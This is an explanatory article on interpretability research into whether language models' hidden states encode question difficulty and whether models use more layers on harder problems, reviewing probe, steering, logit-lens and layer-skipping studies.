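# Do language models process hard, unfamiliar or open-ended questions differently inside?

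## What counts as a different way of processing a question?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. The same network handles "What is 27 + 15?" and a problem from a mathematics olympiad, and its two answers may sound equally confident. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how such networks work inside, can record the numbers a model computes while answering. They have searched these recordings for differences between routine questions and questions that are hard, unfamiliar or open to reasonable disagreement. Part of the motive is practical. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, wanted to know in advance which problems justify the expense of extended reasoning and which could go to a cheaper model. Most of the measurements come from open-weight models, whose internal numbers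 anyone can inspect, and most concern mathematics and code. There is less evidence on open-ended questions.

### From text to hidden states

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. It then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between token positions, so that the vector for "15" can pick up the fact that a plus sign came before it. A multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, then transforms the vector at each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, give the arithmetic, which comes to this once one leaves out a rescaling step:

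h′ = h + Attention(h)

h(next) = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h stands for the vectors entering the layer, one per token. Each part of the layer adds its output to the vectors it receives rather than replacing them. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and its value for one token after a given layer is a hidden state, or activation. A hidden state is the token's starting vector plus everything the layers so far have added, so subtracting the state before a layer from the state after it gives that layer's contribution. After the final layer, the model converts the last token's hidden state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again.

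In a standard transformer, every token passes through every layer, with no loop to hold a token at one layer until a sub-problem is finished. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) points out that the number of layers therefore limits how many steps the model can take in sequence. The last token of the olympiad problem goes through the same layers as the last token of "What is 27 + 15?". A common word in a predictable sentence also gets the same amount of computation as a rare word in a strange one, which *Adaptive Computation Depth via Learned Token Routing in Transformers* (2026) treats as waste to be eliminated. Attention does have more earlier positions to compare in a long prompt, but this extra computation depends on length, so a long easy question requires it just as a long hard one does.

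Some architectures are exceptions. In a mixture-of-experts model, each expert layer holds many alternative MLPs, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. The experts selected can vary from question to question, but their number per token is usually fixed. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the amount of expert computation is then the same however difficult the token is. LongCat-Flash varies this amount by including experts that do nothing, so tokens routed to them need less computation. In one comparison in the *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025), this design used between 4.2 and 7.0 billion parameters per token, while the ordinary design always used 6 billion. *Understanding Dynamic Compute Allocation in Recurrent Transformers* (Moosa, Lohit and colleagues, 2026) lists several more designs that stop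 early, skip layers or repeat a block a variable number of times. In these variable-compute models, which remain a minority, "more effort" can literally mean more computation on a token.

In an ordinary transformer, questions can differ in what each layer adds to the vectors, whether later layers build on those additions, and how many tokens the model processes. When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, the whole text so far passes through every layer again for each new token. Csordás and his co-authors describe this as a way of regaining the loop that the architecture lacks. Writing two thousand tokens of reasoning takes far more arithmetic than writing ten, even though the amount of computation per token is fixed.

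### Hard, unfamiliar and open-ended

A question can depart from the routine in several ways, and it helps to have an example of each.

| Short name | Prompt | Compared with the routine sum |
|---|---|---|
| Routine sum | What is 27 + 15? | The reference point; the answer is 42 |
| Olympiad problem | Some positive real numbers add up to 96, their squares to 144 and their cubes to 216. How many numbers are there? | Much harder, still with one answer (64) |
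| Murg sum | A plonvet holds 27 murgs. Someone adds 15 murgs. How many murgs does the plonvet hold now? | Unfamiliar words, the same arithmetic, the same answer |
| Clinic question | A town with one clinic has received a grant. Should it spend the money on emergency care or on prevention? | No settled answer, on a well-worn topic |

The olympiad problem is adapted from an example in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (Lugoloobi and Russell, 2025). Its three totals are compatible only if every number equals 3/2, so there must be 64 numbers. A solver needs some insight to see this but can check it in a minute.

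Difficulty can be defined for people or for a model. Human difficulty is how hard people find a question, and researchers usually estimate it from success rates. Lugoloobi, Foster and their co-authors used about 4,000 problems from the AMC, a competition for secondary-school students, each with a score between 0 and 1. The scores come from item response theory, a statistical method that rates questions much as chess ratings rate players. Model difficulty is how often a particular model fails a question under a stated way of sampling its answers. For their smaller models, the same researchers drew 50 answers per problem and used the share of correct ones as the success rate. The definition has to include the sampling method because a problem that a model fails on a single attempt may count as solved if only one of five attempts has to be correct. Human and model difficulty often differ, and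 in the researchers' data they matched less closely as one model was allowed to reason more.

Novelty is how little a question resembles what the model was trained on. The murg sum has the same numbers and operation as the routine sum, so harder arithmetic can hardly explain a change in activations between them. The murg sum is only partly novel, because word problems about adding things to containers are common, even though no training text is likely to mention murgs in a plonvet. The olympiad problem can be hard for students but familiar to the model, and quite possibly easy for it, because contest papers and their solutions can end up in training data once they are online.

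An open-ended question is one on which several considerations bear and no single answer is settled. For the clinic question, these include the distance to the next hospital, the size of the grant and the most common illnesses among the clinic's patients. People who agree on all of that may still disagree about how to weigh a death prevented this year against several illnesses prevented later. The question is a familiar one, since arguments over health budgets are common in public debate. Neither sense of difficulty above applies to it, because without an answer key there is no success rate for people or for models. Some open-ended questions are also plainly easy, such as "Should I have tea or coffee with breakfast?" A finding about difficulty in marked mathematics therefore doesn't directly apply to the clinic question, which would need to be measured separately.

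### Four claims of rising strength

Suppose a researcher records the hidden states for the olympiad problem and for the routine sum, and reports that the model processes them differently. This could mean that the activations differ, that the question's difficulty can be read from them, that the amount or form of processing changes, or that the model uses the information about difficulty to produce its answer. Asking the model doesn't establish any of these, because its reply is more generated text. The idea that such text draws on privileged access to the model's internal states is still a hypothesis, according to Barez and colleagues.

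Any two different prompts produce different activations. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves this for standard transformers, under mild assumptions. The final hidden state is a very smooth function of the model's parameters, so the distance between two different prompts' final states is either zero for every setting of the parameters or zero only on a vanishingly thin set of them. The first case is impossible because one can always construct a setting that separates the two prompts. Random initialisation has zero probability of landing in the thin set, and the paper shows that ordinary training never moves a model into it. Billions of comparisons on six language models also found no two prompts with the same state. Even "27 + 15" and "27 + 16" produce different activations, so the mere fact that a hard question and an easy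 one do too gives no information about difficulty.

The claim that difficulty can be read from a model's activations is stronger, and researchers usually test it with a linear probe, a simple model that multiplies each number in a hidden state by a learned weight and adds up the results to make a prediction. Lugoloobi and Russell ran 500 competition problems with human difficulty scores through 60 models. For each layer, they trained a probe on four-fifths of the problems and tested it on the rest, rotating until every problem had been in the test set. They used the Spearman correlation to measure how well the probe's ranking of the problems matched the human one, from −1 for exact reversal to 1 for a perfect match. When the property is a yes or a no, such as whether the model will solve the problem, researchers tend to report the AUROC instead, which is the chance that the probe gives a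 randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing yields 0.5, while an AUROC of 0.78 means that the probe scores a solved problem above a failed one in 78 of 100 such pairs.

It is easy to read too much into a probe's high score. If the hidden state uniquely identifies the prompt, then anything that can be worked out from the prompt can in principle be worked out from the hidden state. *Before the Choice* (2026) similarly argues that hidden states hold no knowledge that was missing from the input, and that the purpose of probing is to discover how the model represents and organises what was already there. *Excess Separability* (2026) warns that a sufficiently powerful probe might do the working out itself. This is why probes are kept simple and compared with a surface baseline, a predictor that uses only the text, for instance its length or word counts.

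When Lugoloobi and colleagues used linear probes to predict how difficult humans find the AMC problems, the predictions reached Spearman correlations of 0.83 to 0.87. A baseline built from weighted word counts reached 0.72 to 0.74, and length alone reached 0.15. Vocabulary therefore predicts much of a problem's difficulty rank, and the evidence for something beyond vocabulary is a gap of roughly 0.09 to 0.15. Other controls include retraining the probe on random labels. A failed probe is weak evidence that the property is absent, since the model may store it in a form that a weighted sum cannot pick up.

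Even a clean decoding result is little evidence of how a model processes a question. The hidden state for the olympiad problem could clearly encode its difficulty even if each layer did the same kind of work as for the routine sum. To show that the amount or form of processing changes, researchers have to measure properties of the processing itself, such as how much each layer adds, how many coordinates account for most of a vector's size, or how early the eventual prediction takes shape (which a technique called the logit lens can estimate). The architecture fixes the number of arithmetic operations, so "amount" here means how much of that computation matters to the result.

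Layer skipping is one way to test this. Csordás and colleagues run a prompt once and record the residual stream. They then run it again with one layer switched off, so that its input passes through unchanged, and measure how much each later layer's contribution changes relative to its original size. A large change indicates that the later layer depended on the skipped one. If hard questions showed more of this dependence in deep layers than easy ones did, that would be evidence of deeper processing. But the questions would have to be well matched. Our olympiad problem is several times longer than the routine sum and refers to squares and cubes, and either could produce a difference unrelated to difficulty.

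The claim that the model uses the information is the strongest, because it implies that the answer would have changed if the information had been missing or altered. Testing this requires an intervention, such as steering or ablation. In steering, a researcher multiplies a chosen direction by a strength, adds it to the hidden states, and observes how the output changes. The direction can come from a probe. For example, Lugoloobi and Russell added the weights of their difficulty probe to the hidden states of a small mathematics model, at strengths from −3 ("easier") to +3 ("harder"), and scored the resulting answers. In ablation, the researcher deletes a component, or subtracts the part of each hidden state that lies along a particular direction, and checks which abilities suffer.

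Barez and colleagues warn that a steering vector may act on several features at once, so the output may change for reasons unrelated to the vector's label. They add that an ablation with no visible effect does not prove that the model wasn't using the removed information, because the model may hold a second copy elsewhere or reach the same answer another way.

Still, interventions have shown that models often don't use the properties that probes can read from their activations. Belinkov (2021) had already identified this as a main limitation of probing in *Probing Classifiers*. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) broke activations down into separate features and removed some of them. Removing features that both the probe and the model relied on flipped the model's output far more often than removing the same number that only the probe relied on. Much of what a probe picks up may therefore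 be a by-product of the computation.

A layer can also affect a model's answer through information that probes mostly fail to find there. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports on image transformers that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing the activations of the tokens covering the objects flipped the prediction, although probes there recovered little about the count. In the final layer, probes could read the count accurately from those tokens, but replacing their activations no longer affected the prediction. Counting objects in images is a narrow task, and the extent of the mismatch may well be different in a language model facing the olympiad problem. But the result shows that a probe's failure to find difficulty in some layer would not prove that the layer plays no part in handling it.

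## Can a question's difficulty be read from a model's activations before it answers?

A linear probe can rank competition mathematics problems by human difficulty fairly accurately, using a model's hidden states after it has processed the prompt but before it begins to answer. It is less clear how much this adds to what can be predicted from a problem's wording alone, and even less clear whether the model uses the information.

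### One probe, step by step

To predict the human difficulty of the olympiad problem with the method Lugoloobi and colleagues used in February 2026, a researcher first puts the problem into the model's chat template, a fixed wrapping of special tokens that marks where the user's message ends and the reply begins. The last few tokens of the template are identical for every question, which makes them a convenient place to read the hidden states. Apart from effects of position, the hidden states there can differ between two questions only because attention has brought information forward from the questions.

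The model then processes the prompt once, without generating anything, and the researcher saves the hidden state at every layer for each of these template tokens. The probe is a weighted sum of the numbers in one such state, h₁ to h_D, of which there are usually a few thousand:

predicted difficulty = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_D h_D

The weights come from problems whose difficulty is already known, 640 of them in this case. With thousands of weights and only 640 problems, ordinary regression could reproduce every training score exactly and still be useless on a new problem. Lugoloobi and colleagues therefore used ridge regression, which picks the weights that minimise

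(sum of squared errors) + α × (w₁² + w₂² + … + w_D²)

The second term penalises large weights, which discourages the probe from relying on quirks of a few training problems. The number α sets the strength of the penalty.

The researchers trained a probe for every combination of layer, token position and α, and kept the one that did best on 160 further problems. They then ran it once on 2,975 problems not used in training or selection. If the olympiad problem was one of these, only the rank of its score among the others would affect the result.

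Lugoloobi and Russell had used a less strict test in October 2025. They chose the best layer and position using the same scores they reported, which favours combinations that scored well by chance. But the stricter test produced correlations about as high, so chance probably doesn't explain much of the earlier result.

### Turning success rates into difficulty scores

The share of people who solve a problem depends on who attempted it. If 40% of entrants solve one problem in a contest for beginners, and 40% solve another in a contest for strong students, the second problem is harder. Item response theory allows for this by estimating the difficulty of every problem and the ability of every person at the same time. In its simplest version, the chance that a person of ability θ solves a problem of difficulty b is

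P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − θ))

Someone whose ability θ equals the problem's difficulty b has a 50% chance of solving it. An ability one unit higher raises this to 73%, and one unit lower reduces it to 27%. The fitting procedure chooses the values of θ and b that make the recorded right and wrong answers most probable. A problem gets a high b if people who do well on everything else get it wrong. Putting two contests on one scale also requires a link between them, such as students who entered both.

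Lugoloobi and Russell's difficulty scores for the AMC problems came from students' results, and their scores for Codeforces, a site that hosts programming contests, also came from human performance. For GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, they applied the same method to the successes and failures of language models on a public leaderboard. A GSM8K score is therefore a kind of model difficulty, though it describes models in general rather than the one being probed.

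### Sixty models and three sets of problems

| Problems | Source of the difficulty scores | Best correlation | Reduction in the gap to a perfect score when a model is ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMC mathematics | Students | 0.88 | About 10% |
| Codeforces programming | Human contestants | 0.81 | About 14% |
| GSM8K word problems | Language models | 0.58 | About 5% |

The last column follows from a curve that Lugoloobi and Russell fitted to the results of their 60 models (56 of them for the two mathematics sets):

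1 − ρ = C × N^(−α)

Here ρ is a model's best correlation, N is its number of parameters, C is a constant and α is the rate of improvement (not the penalty from the previous formula). The value of α was 0.045 for AMC, 0.066 for Codeforces and 0.020 for GSM8K. The researchers describe the trend on AMC as strong, but model size accounts for only 40% of the variation between models on AMC and 12% on GSM8K.

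I would put more weight on how little size matters.

On AMC, probes scored between 0.82 and 0.88 at ranking problems by human difficulty from the models' activations, and even models with half a billion parameters reached 0.82. Models that small presumably solve far fewer of the problems than one with 70 billion parameters, so what the probe detects has little to do with the model's ability to find the answer.

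Lugoloobi and Russell attribute the gap between 0.88 and 0.58 to whether the difficulty scores came from humans or models, and conclude that models encode human difficulty better than model difficulty. But the two sets of scores also cover different problems. GSM8K problems are all elementary, so there may be less difference in difficulty to detect. A fair comparison needs human and model scores for the same questions.

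### Human and model difficulty on the same questions

Lugoloobi and colleagues made this comparison with the AMC problems in their February 2026 follow-up. The table shows the correlations for probes and for the word-count baseline, which gives more weight to words that are rare in the other problems. GPT-OSS-20B is an open-weight model from OpenAI whose reasoning effort users can set to low, medium or high.

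| Model | Human difficulty, probe | Human difficulty, word counts | Model difficulty, probe | Model difficulty, word counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low effort | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium effort | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high effort | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

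Human difficulty is easier to read in every row, so the earlier conclusion survives the fairer test. The two kinds of difficulty also come apart. At every level of effort, a probe trained on GPT-OSS-20B's own record identified its failures better than the human scores did. As effort rose, the correlation between that probe's predictions and human difficulty fell from about 0.65 to about 0.45. (The length of the model's written reasoning, by contrast, followed human difficulty more closely.)

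The fall from 0.58 to 0.40 is harder to interpret. Lugoloobi and colleagues infer that extended reasoning makes the model's chance of success less accessible to a linear probe. This is plausible, since the outcome may then depend more on what happens during the reasoning. But the measured success rates also become a worse target for the probe. The researchers sampled only five answers per problem from GPT-OSS-20B, against 50 from the Qwen models, so a success rate could take just six values. The share of AMC problems that the model solved by majority vote rose from 60% at low effort to 84% at high effort, so more problems were probably tied at or near five out of five. Ties and noise make a ranking hard to predict by any method, and the word-count baseline also fell, from 0.42 to 0.25. Repeating the experiment with 50 samples per problem would help separate these explanations.

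The researchers report a similar decline when the probe only has to predict whether the majority vote will be correct. Its average AUROC across three sets of problems falls from 0.78 at low effort to 0.64 at high effort. On MATH, which has 5,000 test problems, it stays at about 0.85. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, a harder contest, it drops from 0.73 to 0.38. The model solved 28 of those 30 problems at high effort, so the 0.38 depends on how the probe scored only two failures. The AMC problems give a more reliable estimate of the decline, from 0.79 to 0.69.

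Probes that predict whether a model will answer correctly also transfer imperfectly between sets of problems. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a probe trained on MATH reached an AUROC of 0.72 on GSM8K, close to the 0.77 of a probe trained on GSM8K. For GPT-OSS-20B at low effort, a probe trained on GSM8K reached 0.66 on MATH, well below the 0.85 of a probe trained on MATH. Some of what a probe learns is therefore specific to the kind of problem it was trained on.

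### How much of difficulty is in the wording?

A problem's wording can indicate a lot about how hard it is. A problem about complex roots is likely to be harder than one about the price of apples, and a predictor can learn this without being able to solve either. Squaring the correlations in the table gives a rough measure of how much of the variation in difficulty ranks each predictor accounts for. For human difficulty, word counts account for 52% to 55% and the probes for 69% to 76%, so word counts account for between two-thirds and four-fifths as much variation as the probes. For model difficulty, they account for about 40% to just over half as much.

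These shares are minimums, because word counts leave out word order and the structure of the formulas. A predictor that used either might account for more of the gap. Length is a weaker predictor than vocabulary for model difficulty too, with correlations of 0.19 to 0.30.

In *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models*, Lee, Yin and colleagues (2025) also controlled for topic. They trained probes to predict the difficulty ratings of mathematics problems in the DeepMath dataset. The predictions had correlations of 0.82 to 0.87 with the ratings in three models with seven or eight billion parameters. They then calculated partial correlations, which measure the agreement that remains after removing what other variables predict. These variables were the prompt's length, its topic, and the entropy of the model's prediction for the first token of its answer (how evenly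 the model spreads its probabilities over the possible tokens). The correlation fell from 0.85 to 0.10 for Qwen2.5-7B, from 0.82 to 0.29 for Llama-3.1-8B, and from 0.87 to 0.43 for a version of Qwen trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model.

The Qwen probe may add more than 0.10 to what the text provides, because controlling for entropy also removes information that only the model supplies. Entropy is a product of the model's own processing, and in Qwen it had a correlation of 0.60 with the ratings. A better test would control only for length and topic. The same probes did much worse on MATH500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, with correlations of 0.25 to 0.47. Those correlations were about as high within single subjects as across all subjects, so topic doesn't explain them.

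*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) compared a probe with prompt length as predictors of whether a model's code would pass its tests. Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, attempted 444 programming tasks from the LiveCodeBench benchmark, and about 40% of its first attempts passed. A probe on the hidden state at the last prompt token predicted which attempts would pass with an AUROC of 0.881, averaged over 50 random splits of the tasks. Prompt length alone reached 0.657.

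To remove the effect of prompt length, Di Cicco used a linear fit to predict each of the 2,560 numbers in the hidden state from the number of tokens in the prompt, then subtracted the predictions. A new probe trained on the remaining values still reached 0.842. Length therefore explains little of the result, although this method removes only linear effects.

Di Cicco included no word-count baseline to test how well vocabulary alone predicts success. Lugoloobi and colleagues included one in their LiveCodeBench tests of other models, where they counted a task as solved if any of five attempts passed. For their three smaller models, word counts reached an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86, while the probes reached 0.81 to 0.91. The two studies can't be compared directly because they used different models and definitions of success, but these results suggest that 0.657 was an easy baseline to beat.

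### The same problems in 21 languages

Translation offers another way to separate difficulty from vocabulary. Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2026), in *A Shared Geometry of Difficulty in Multilingual Language Models*, used GPT-5.1 to translate 3,975 AMC problems into 20 languages. They trained each probe on one language and tested it on all 21, using problems held out of training in every language. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average correlation was 0.82 when the training and test languages were the same and 0.78 when they differed.

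A probe that had only learned which English words go with hard problems wouldn't work in Telugu, so these probes must detect something that survives translation. That could be difficulty, but it could also be subject matter or notation, because a geometry problem is still about geometry in Telugu and its formulas barely change. The researchers checked several surface features one at a time, including length and the number of typesetting commands, digits and operators. The features' average correlations with difficulty ranged from 0.10 to 0.32, far below those of the probes. But the researchers didn't combine the features into a single predictor or control for topic.

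When probes for Llama-3.1-8B were tested in the language they were trained on, they peaked near the top of the model, at layer 30 of 32 on average. When they were tested in a different language, they peaked around layer 16. Civelli and colleagues conclude that all the languages share an early representation of difficulty, which later layers adapt to each language. Using the late layer for a test in another language lowered the correlation by 0.19 compared with the best layer for that pair, while using the middle layer for a test in the same language lowered it by only 0.02. So nearly all of the information about difficulty that probes can read is present halfway through the model, and the upper half mostly changes how it is represented.

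The other models showed the same order, though sometimes less sharply. In Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, the peaks were at layers 20 and 13, and using layer 20 across languages reduced performance by just 0.05.

### Predicting the quality of an answer not yet written

Rather than train on prompts alone, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Already Knows*, also used the hidden states that a model passes through while it writes. They borrowed the idea of a value function from reinforcement learning. The value of a state is the reward that one can expect, on average, if the model continues from there. In their method the reward is the quality of the finished answer, so every earlier state satisfies

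V(current state) = γ × average of V(next state)

where γ is a discount factor. Zhu and colleagues trained a small neural network to estimate V. At each token, training moves the estimate towards the estimate for the following token, and at the final token it moves it towards the actual reward. Information about the outcome gradually works its way back to the beginning. When a new question arrives, the network needs only the initial hidden state, and a low value there means that the question is hard for that model.

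Zhu and colleagues called a question easy if the model answered it correctly three times out of three. Across two vision-language models and six sets of questions, their estimator's AUC ranged from 0.67 on GSM8K to 0.94 on MMBench, a set of questions about images. MMBench covers many types of question, so part of its high score may come from the estimator learning which types a model does badly on. GSM8K has fewer such clues. The estimator is a two-layer network rather than a weighted sum, so it has more capacity to compute difficulty itself. Zhu and colleagues didn't compare it with a predictor trained on the text alone.

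Asking the models to judge how hard the questions were was much less successful. The AUCs were between 0.45 and 0.52 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which is no better than guessing, and between 0.38 and 0.60 for the other model. An estimator trained on one text model and applied to another also did no better than guessing, with AUCs of 0.47 and 0.50. This is unsurprising, because nothing makes separately trained networks store the same information in the same coordinates.

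Zhu and colleagues included a small test on open-ended requests about images, with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.92. A request counted as hard if a separate model graded the answer below 50 out of 100. The method can therefore predict low grades on such requests, but a high grade for a fluent answer wouldn't settle the clinic question.

### Does the model use the information?

Lugoloobi and colleagues built a router that uses activations to predict each available model's chance of success, weighs that against the model's cost, and sends the problem to the best candidate. On MATH, it matched the 92% accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B at high effort for about 70% less money. But the router is a separate program, so it can work whether or not the models use this information themselves.

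Some evidence suggests that information readable from a model's activations can fail to reach its output. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) studied the kind of help a request calls for rather than its difficulty: whether it needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or other processing, and whether it would change something, as booking a flight does. In four open-weight models, probes got all three right for 92% to 95% of requests, while the models' own replies did so for only 54% to 69%. The comparison favoured the probes, which had learned from 1,600 labelled requests, while the prompts contained only four examples. Choo and colleagues note that they didn't test whether the models use the information when they choose or operate tools. A model could do so even if it fails to report the information when asked directly.

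Steering is a more direct test. In Lugoloobi and Russell's experiment, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 64.7% of MATH500 without steering. Steering towards "easier" raised accuracy on problems of every predicted difficulty, most of all at the greatest strength, −3. Steering towards "harder" mostly lowered accuracy, but at +1 it raised accuracy on hard problems. At first sight, the model seems to rely on this direction when it solves problems.

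The olympiad problem suggests another explanation, that steering improves accuracy by repairing broken outputs. Both without steering and at +3, the model repeats the fragment "legitim" until it reaches the length limit. At −3 it writes some Python code and arrives at 64. Lugoloobi and Russell credit the improvement in accuracy to preventing such failures. Any change to the activations that broke the loop might have helped. The steered model also writes more code in general, so the direction may encode a tendency to write code along with, or instead of, an estimate of difficulty.

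This would be clearer if the paper also reported the gain from steering on problems where the unsteered model had already produced a proper attempt, and the effect of steering with a random vector of the same size. Its steering results also come from a single small model.

The same researchers then trained this model further with reinforcement learning and probed it after every step. Its accuracy rose to a peak of 76.2%. After they removed the overall trend, accuracy tended to be higher at steps where human difficulty was easier to read, and lower at steps where the GSM8K scores were easier to read. This correlation comes from one training run and can't show that a clearer representation of difficulty produced the better answers.

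Lee and colleagues tried to find the components responsible. Each layer's attention is split into several units, called heads, that work in parallel. In the final layer of Qwen2.5-7B, the researchers kept one head at a time, set the others to zero, and measured how far the result pointed along their probe's direction. Four heads favoured easy problems and four favoured hard ones. When the researchers doubled the output of the "hard" heads and cut the output of the "easy" heads to a tenth, the probe's average estimate for problems rated 3 rose from 2.7 to 3.8. But the researchers had chosen these heads for their effect on the same probe, so some increase was almost guaranteed.

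A later, fairer test used new problems and a separately trained probe. Pushing Qwen towards "easy" lowered the difficulty estimate by 0.135 through the chosen heads, but by 0.370 through random heads. Pushing it towards "hard" lowered the estimate slightly instead of raising it. In the DeepSeek-trained version, the push towards "easy" lowered the estimate by 0.653 through the chosen heads and by only 0.073 through random heads. On the push towards "hard", however, heads matched to the chosen ones only by activation size had more than twice the effect.

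Pushing these heads towards "hard" made Llama's answers 289 tokens longer on average and the DeepSeek-trained model's answers 101 tokens shorter, compared with the size-matched heads. The heads evidently affect the output, but the results don't establish that they do so by representing difficulty.

The evidence is therefore good only for the first two of the four claims about different processing. The activations differ, and a probe can read difficulty from them, including some difficulty that word counts miss. The claim that a model uses this information rests on one steering experiment with an obvious rival explanation and on head interventions with inconsistent controls. These probes don't test the remaining claim, that a hard problem changes the amount or form of processing.

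## Does a model use more of its layers on harder questions?

When researchers average over whole problems, pretrained language models appear to use their layers in much the same way on hard questions as on easy ones. Tests that control difficulty more tightly have found some differences, mostly small. Every token passes through every layer of an ordinary transformer, so "using more layers" means that the result depends on computation in later layers. A model's effective depth is how far up the layers this dependence extends. Researchers estimate it either by reading predictions from the middle layers or by switching layers off.

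### The logit lens and layer skipping

The logit lens, which a blogger known as nostalgebraist proposed in 2020, treats a middle layer as if it were the last. A model normally makes its prediction by rescaling the final hidden state and multiplying it by a large matrix W, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score, or logit. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities. All layers add to the same residual stream, so the same operation also works on the hidden state h_l after an earlier layer l:

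p_l = softmax(W × Norm(h_l))

For the routine sum, "42" might become the most likely token at layer 20 of 32 and stay that way. The answer would then be settled at layer 20, and the upper layers would only adjust the probabilities. Researchers usually compare the whole distribution p_l with the final one, often using the KL divergence, which is zero when the two are identical.

The lens can miss an answer that is already in a hidden state if it is stored in a form W can't decode. Answers also become readable at different depths in different models. In *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) tested several model families on kinship questions. Words such as "uncle" became readable about two-thirds of the way up through the layers, earliest in Phi-4 and latest in the Qwen2.5 models. An answer that becomes readable late may therefore reflect how a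 model stores information rather than how much computation it does.

For layer skipping, suppose that layer l normally adds the vector c_l to the residual stream, but adds c̄_l when an earlier layer is switched off. The effect of the skipped layer on layer l is

‖c_l − c̄_l‖ / ‖c_l‖

where the double bars stand for a vector's length. Csordás and colleagues took the largest effect over all tokens and prompts, in case some deep layers matter only occasionally. They also ran a version that skips the layer only for tokens up to a chosen position and measures the effect only on tokens after it. This separates results that the model reuses later from work that merely helps it predict the next token.

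### What changes halfway up

Most of these experiments used Llama 3.1 70B and ten grade-school problems from GSM8K. Skipping a layer in the first half of the network disrupted the layers above it, while skipping one in the second half barely affected them. Skipping upper layers still changed the model's predictions about as much as skipping lower ones did. But apart from a few at the very top, the upper layers had almost no effect on later tokens. Predictions read from intermediate layers with the logit lens also started to converge on the final prediction about halfway through the network.

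Csordás and colleagues conclude that the first half of the network gathers and combines information, and the second half refines the probabilities for the current token. The direction of each layer's addition to the residual stream fits this account. Through much of the first half, the additions point partly against the existing stream, which suggests that they erase information. From the middle onwards, they point along it and strengthen what is already there.

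Not every model shows this pattern. In Qwen 3 32B, the early layers seem to work independently, and the model only starts combining information across tokens at around layer 40.

### Depth averaged over whole problems

To compare questions of different difficulty, Csordás and colleagues reduced the layer-skipping results to a single depth score. If e_l is the importance of layer l, the score is the average layer number weighted by importance:

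d = (1 × e₁ + 2 × e₂ + … + L × e_L) / (e₁ + e₂ + … + e_L)

In a three-layer model with importances of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, d is 1.7. Reversing the importances, so that the top layer matters most, raises d to 2.3.

The researchers computed the score for 20 random problems at each difficulty level of MATH, and for 20 questions at each number of hops in MQuAKE. A hop is one step in a chain of facts, so asking for the capital of the country where someone was born takes two. The score didn't rise with difficulty or with the number of hops.

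They also tested whether the model works through the steps of a single problem in successive layers. If it worked out one part of a sum and then built on the result, the numbers for later steps should still matter in higher layers. They replaced one token's hidden state at one layer with an uninformative average and measured how much the answer changed. In arithmetic problems, all the numbers mattered until about the middle of the network, whichever step they belonged to.

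Twenty problems per level is a small sample. A more important limitation is that the depth score measures effects on future tokens, to which the upper half of the layers contributes little on any question. The score would hardly change if the olympiad problem made the upper layers contribute more to predicting the next token alone.

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025) used measures without this restriction in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* They compared 12 models based on Qwen2.5 on HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation for a passage), GSM8K and the much harder AIME 2024 contest. They estimated effective depth in three ways: as the layer where additions to the residual stream switch from erasing what is already there to strengthening it, the layer where the KL divergence falls below half its maximum, and the layer where the five most likely tokens begin to overlap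 with the final five. The table gives these layers for three of the models, in the order HellaSwag, GSM8K, AIME.

| Model | Total layers | Switch to strengthening | KL divergence halved | Top tokens overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 28 | 17, 20, 18 | 25, 25, 25 | 26, 26, 26 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 48 | 27, 32, 30 | 40, 41, 42 | 45, 45, 45 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 64 | 43, 46, 43 | 60, 58, 58 | 61, 60, 60 |

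Hu, Zhou and Zhang conclude that the models don't use more layers for harder problems. By the KL measure, however, eight of the 12 models had a greater effective depth on AIME than on GSM8K, though usually by only a layer or two, and none had a smaller one. The switch to strengthening came later on AIME in three models and earlier in four, so the difference depends on the measure. The researchers acknowledge that the measures are also somewhat unstable. For one small model, the KL measure gave an effective depth of 1 on GSM8K but 20 and 24 on the other two sets. These results make a large shift with difficulty unlikely, but they don't rule out a small one.

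### Family stories with two to ten steps

Curth and colleagues suspected that averaging over many tokens and loosely defined difficulty levels could hide such a shift. They used short stories in which each sentence states one family relationship. A two-hop story might say that Michael has a son, John, and that John has a sister, Elizabeth, then end with "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's". The next token should be "daughter". Longer stories require the model to combine up to ten relationships. The answer is always one token, so the model has to do any reasoning without writing out intermediate steps.

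In several of the larger pretrained models, including Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, correct answers first appeared in the logit lens several layers earlier for easier stories than for harder ones. Most of the smaller models showed no difference, but they did badly on the task, so there is little to compare.

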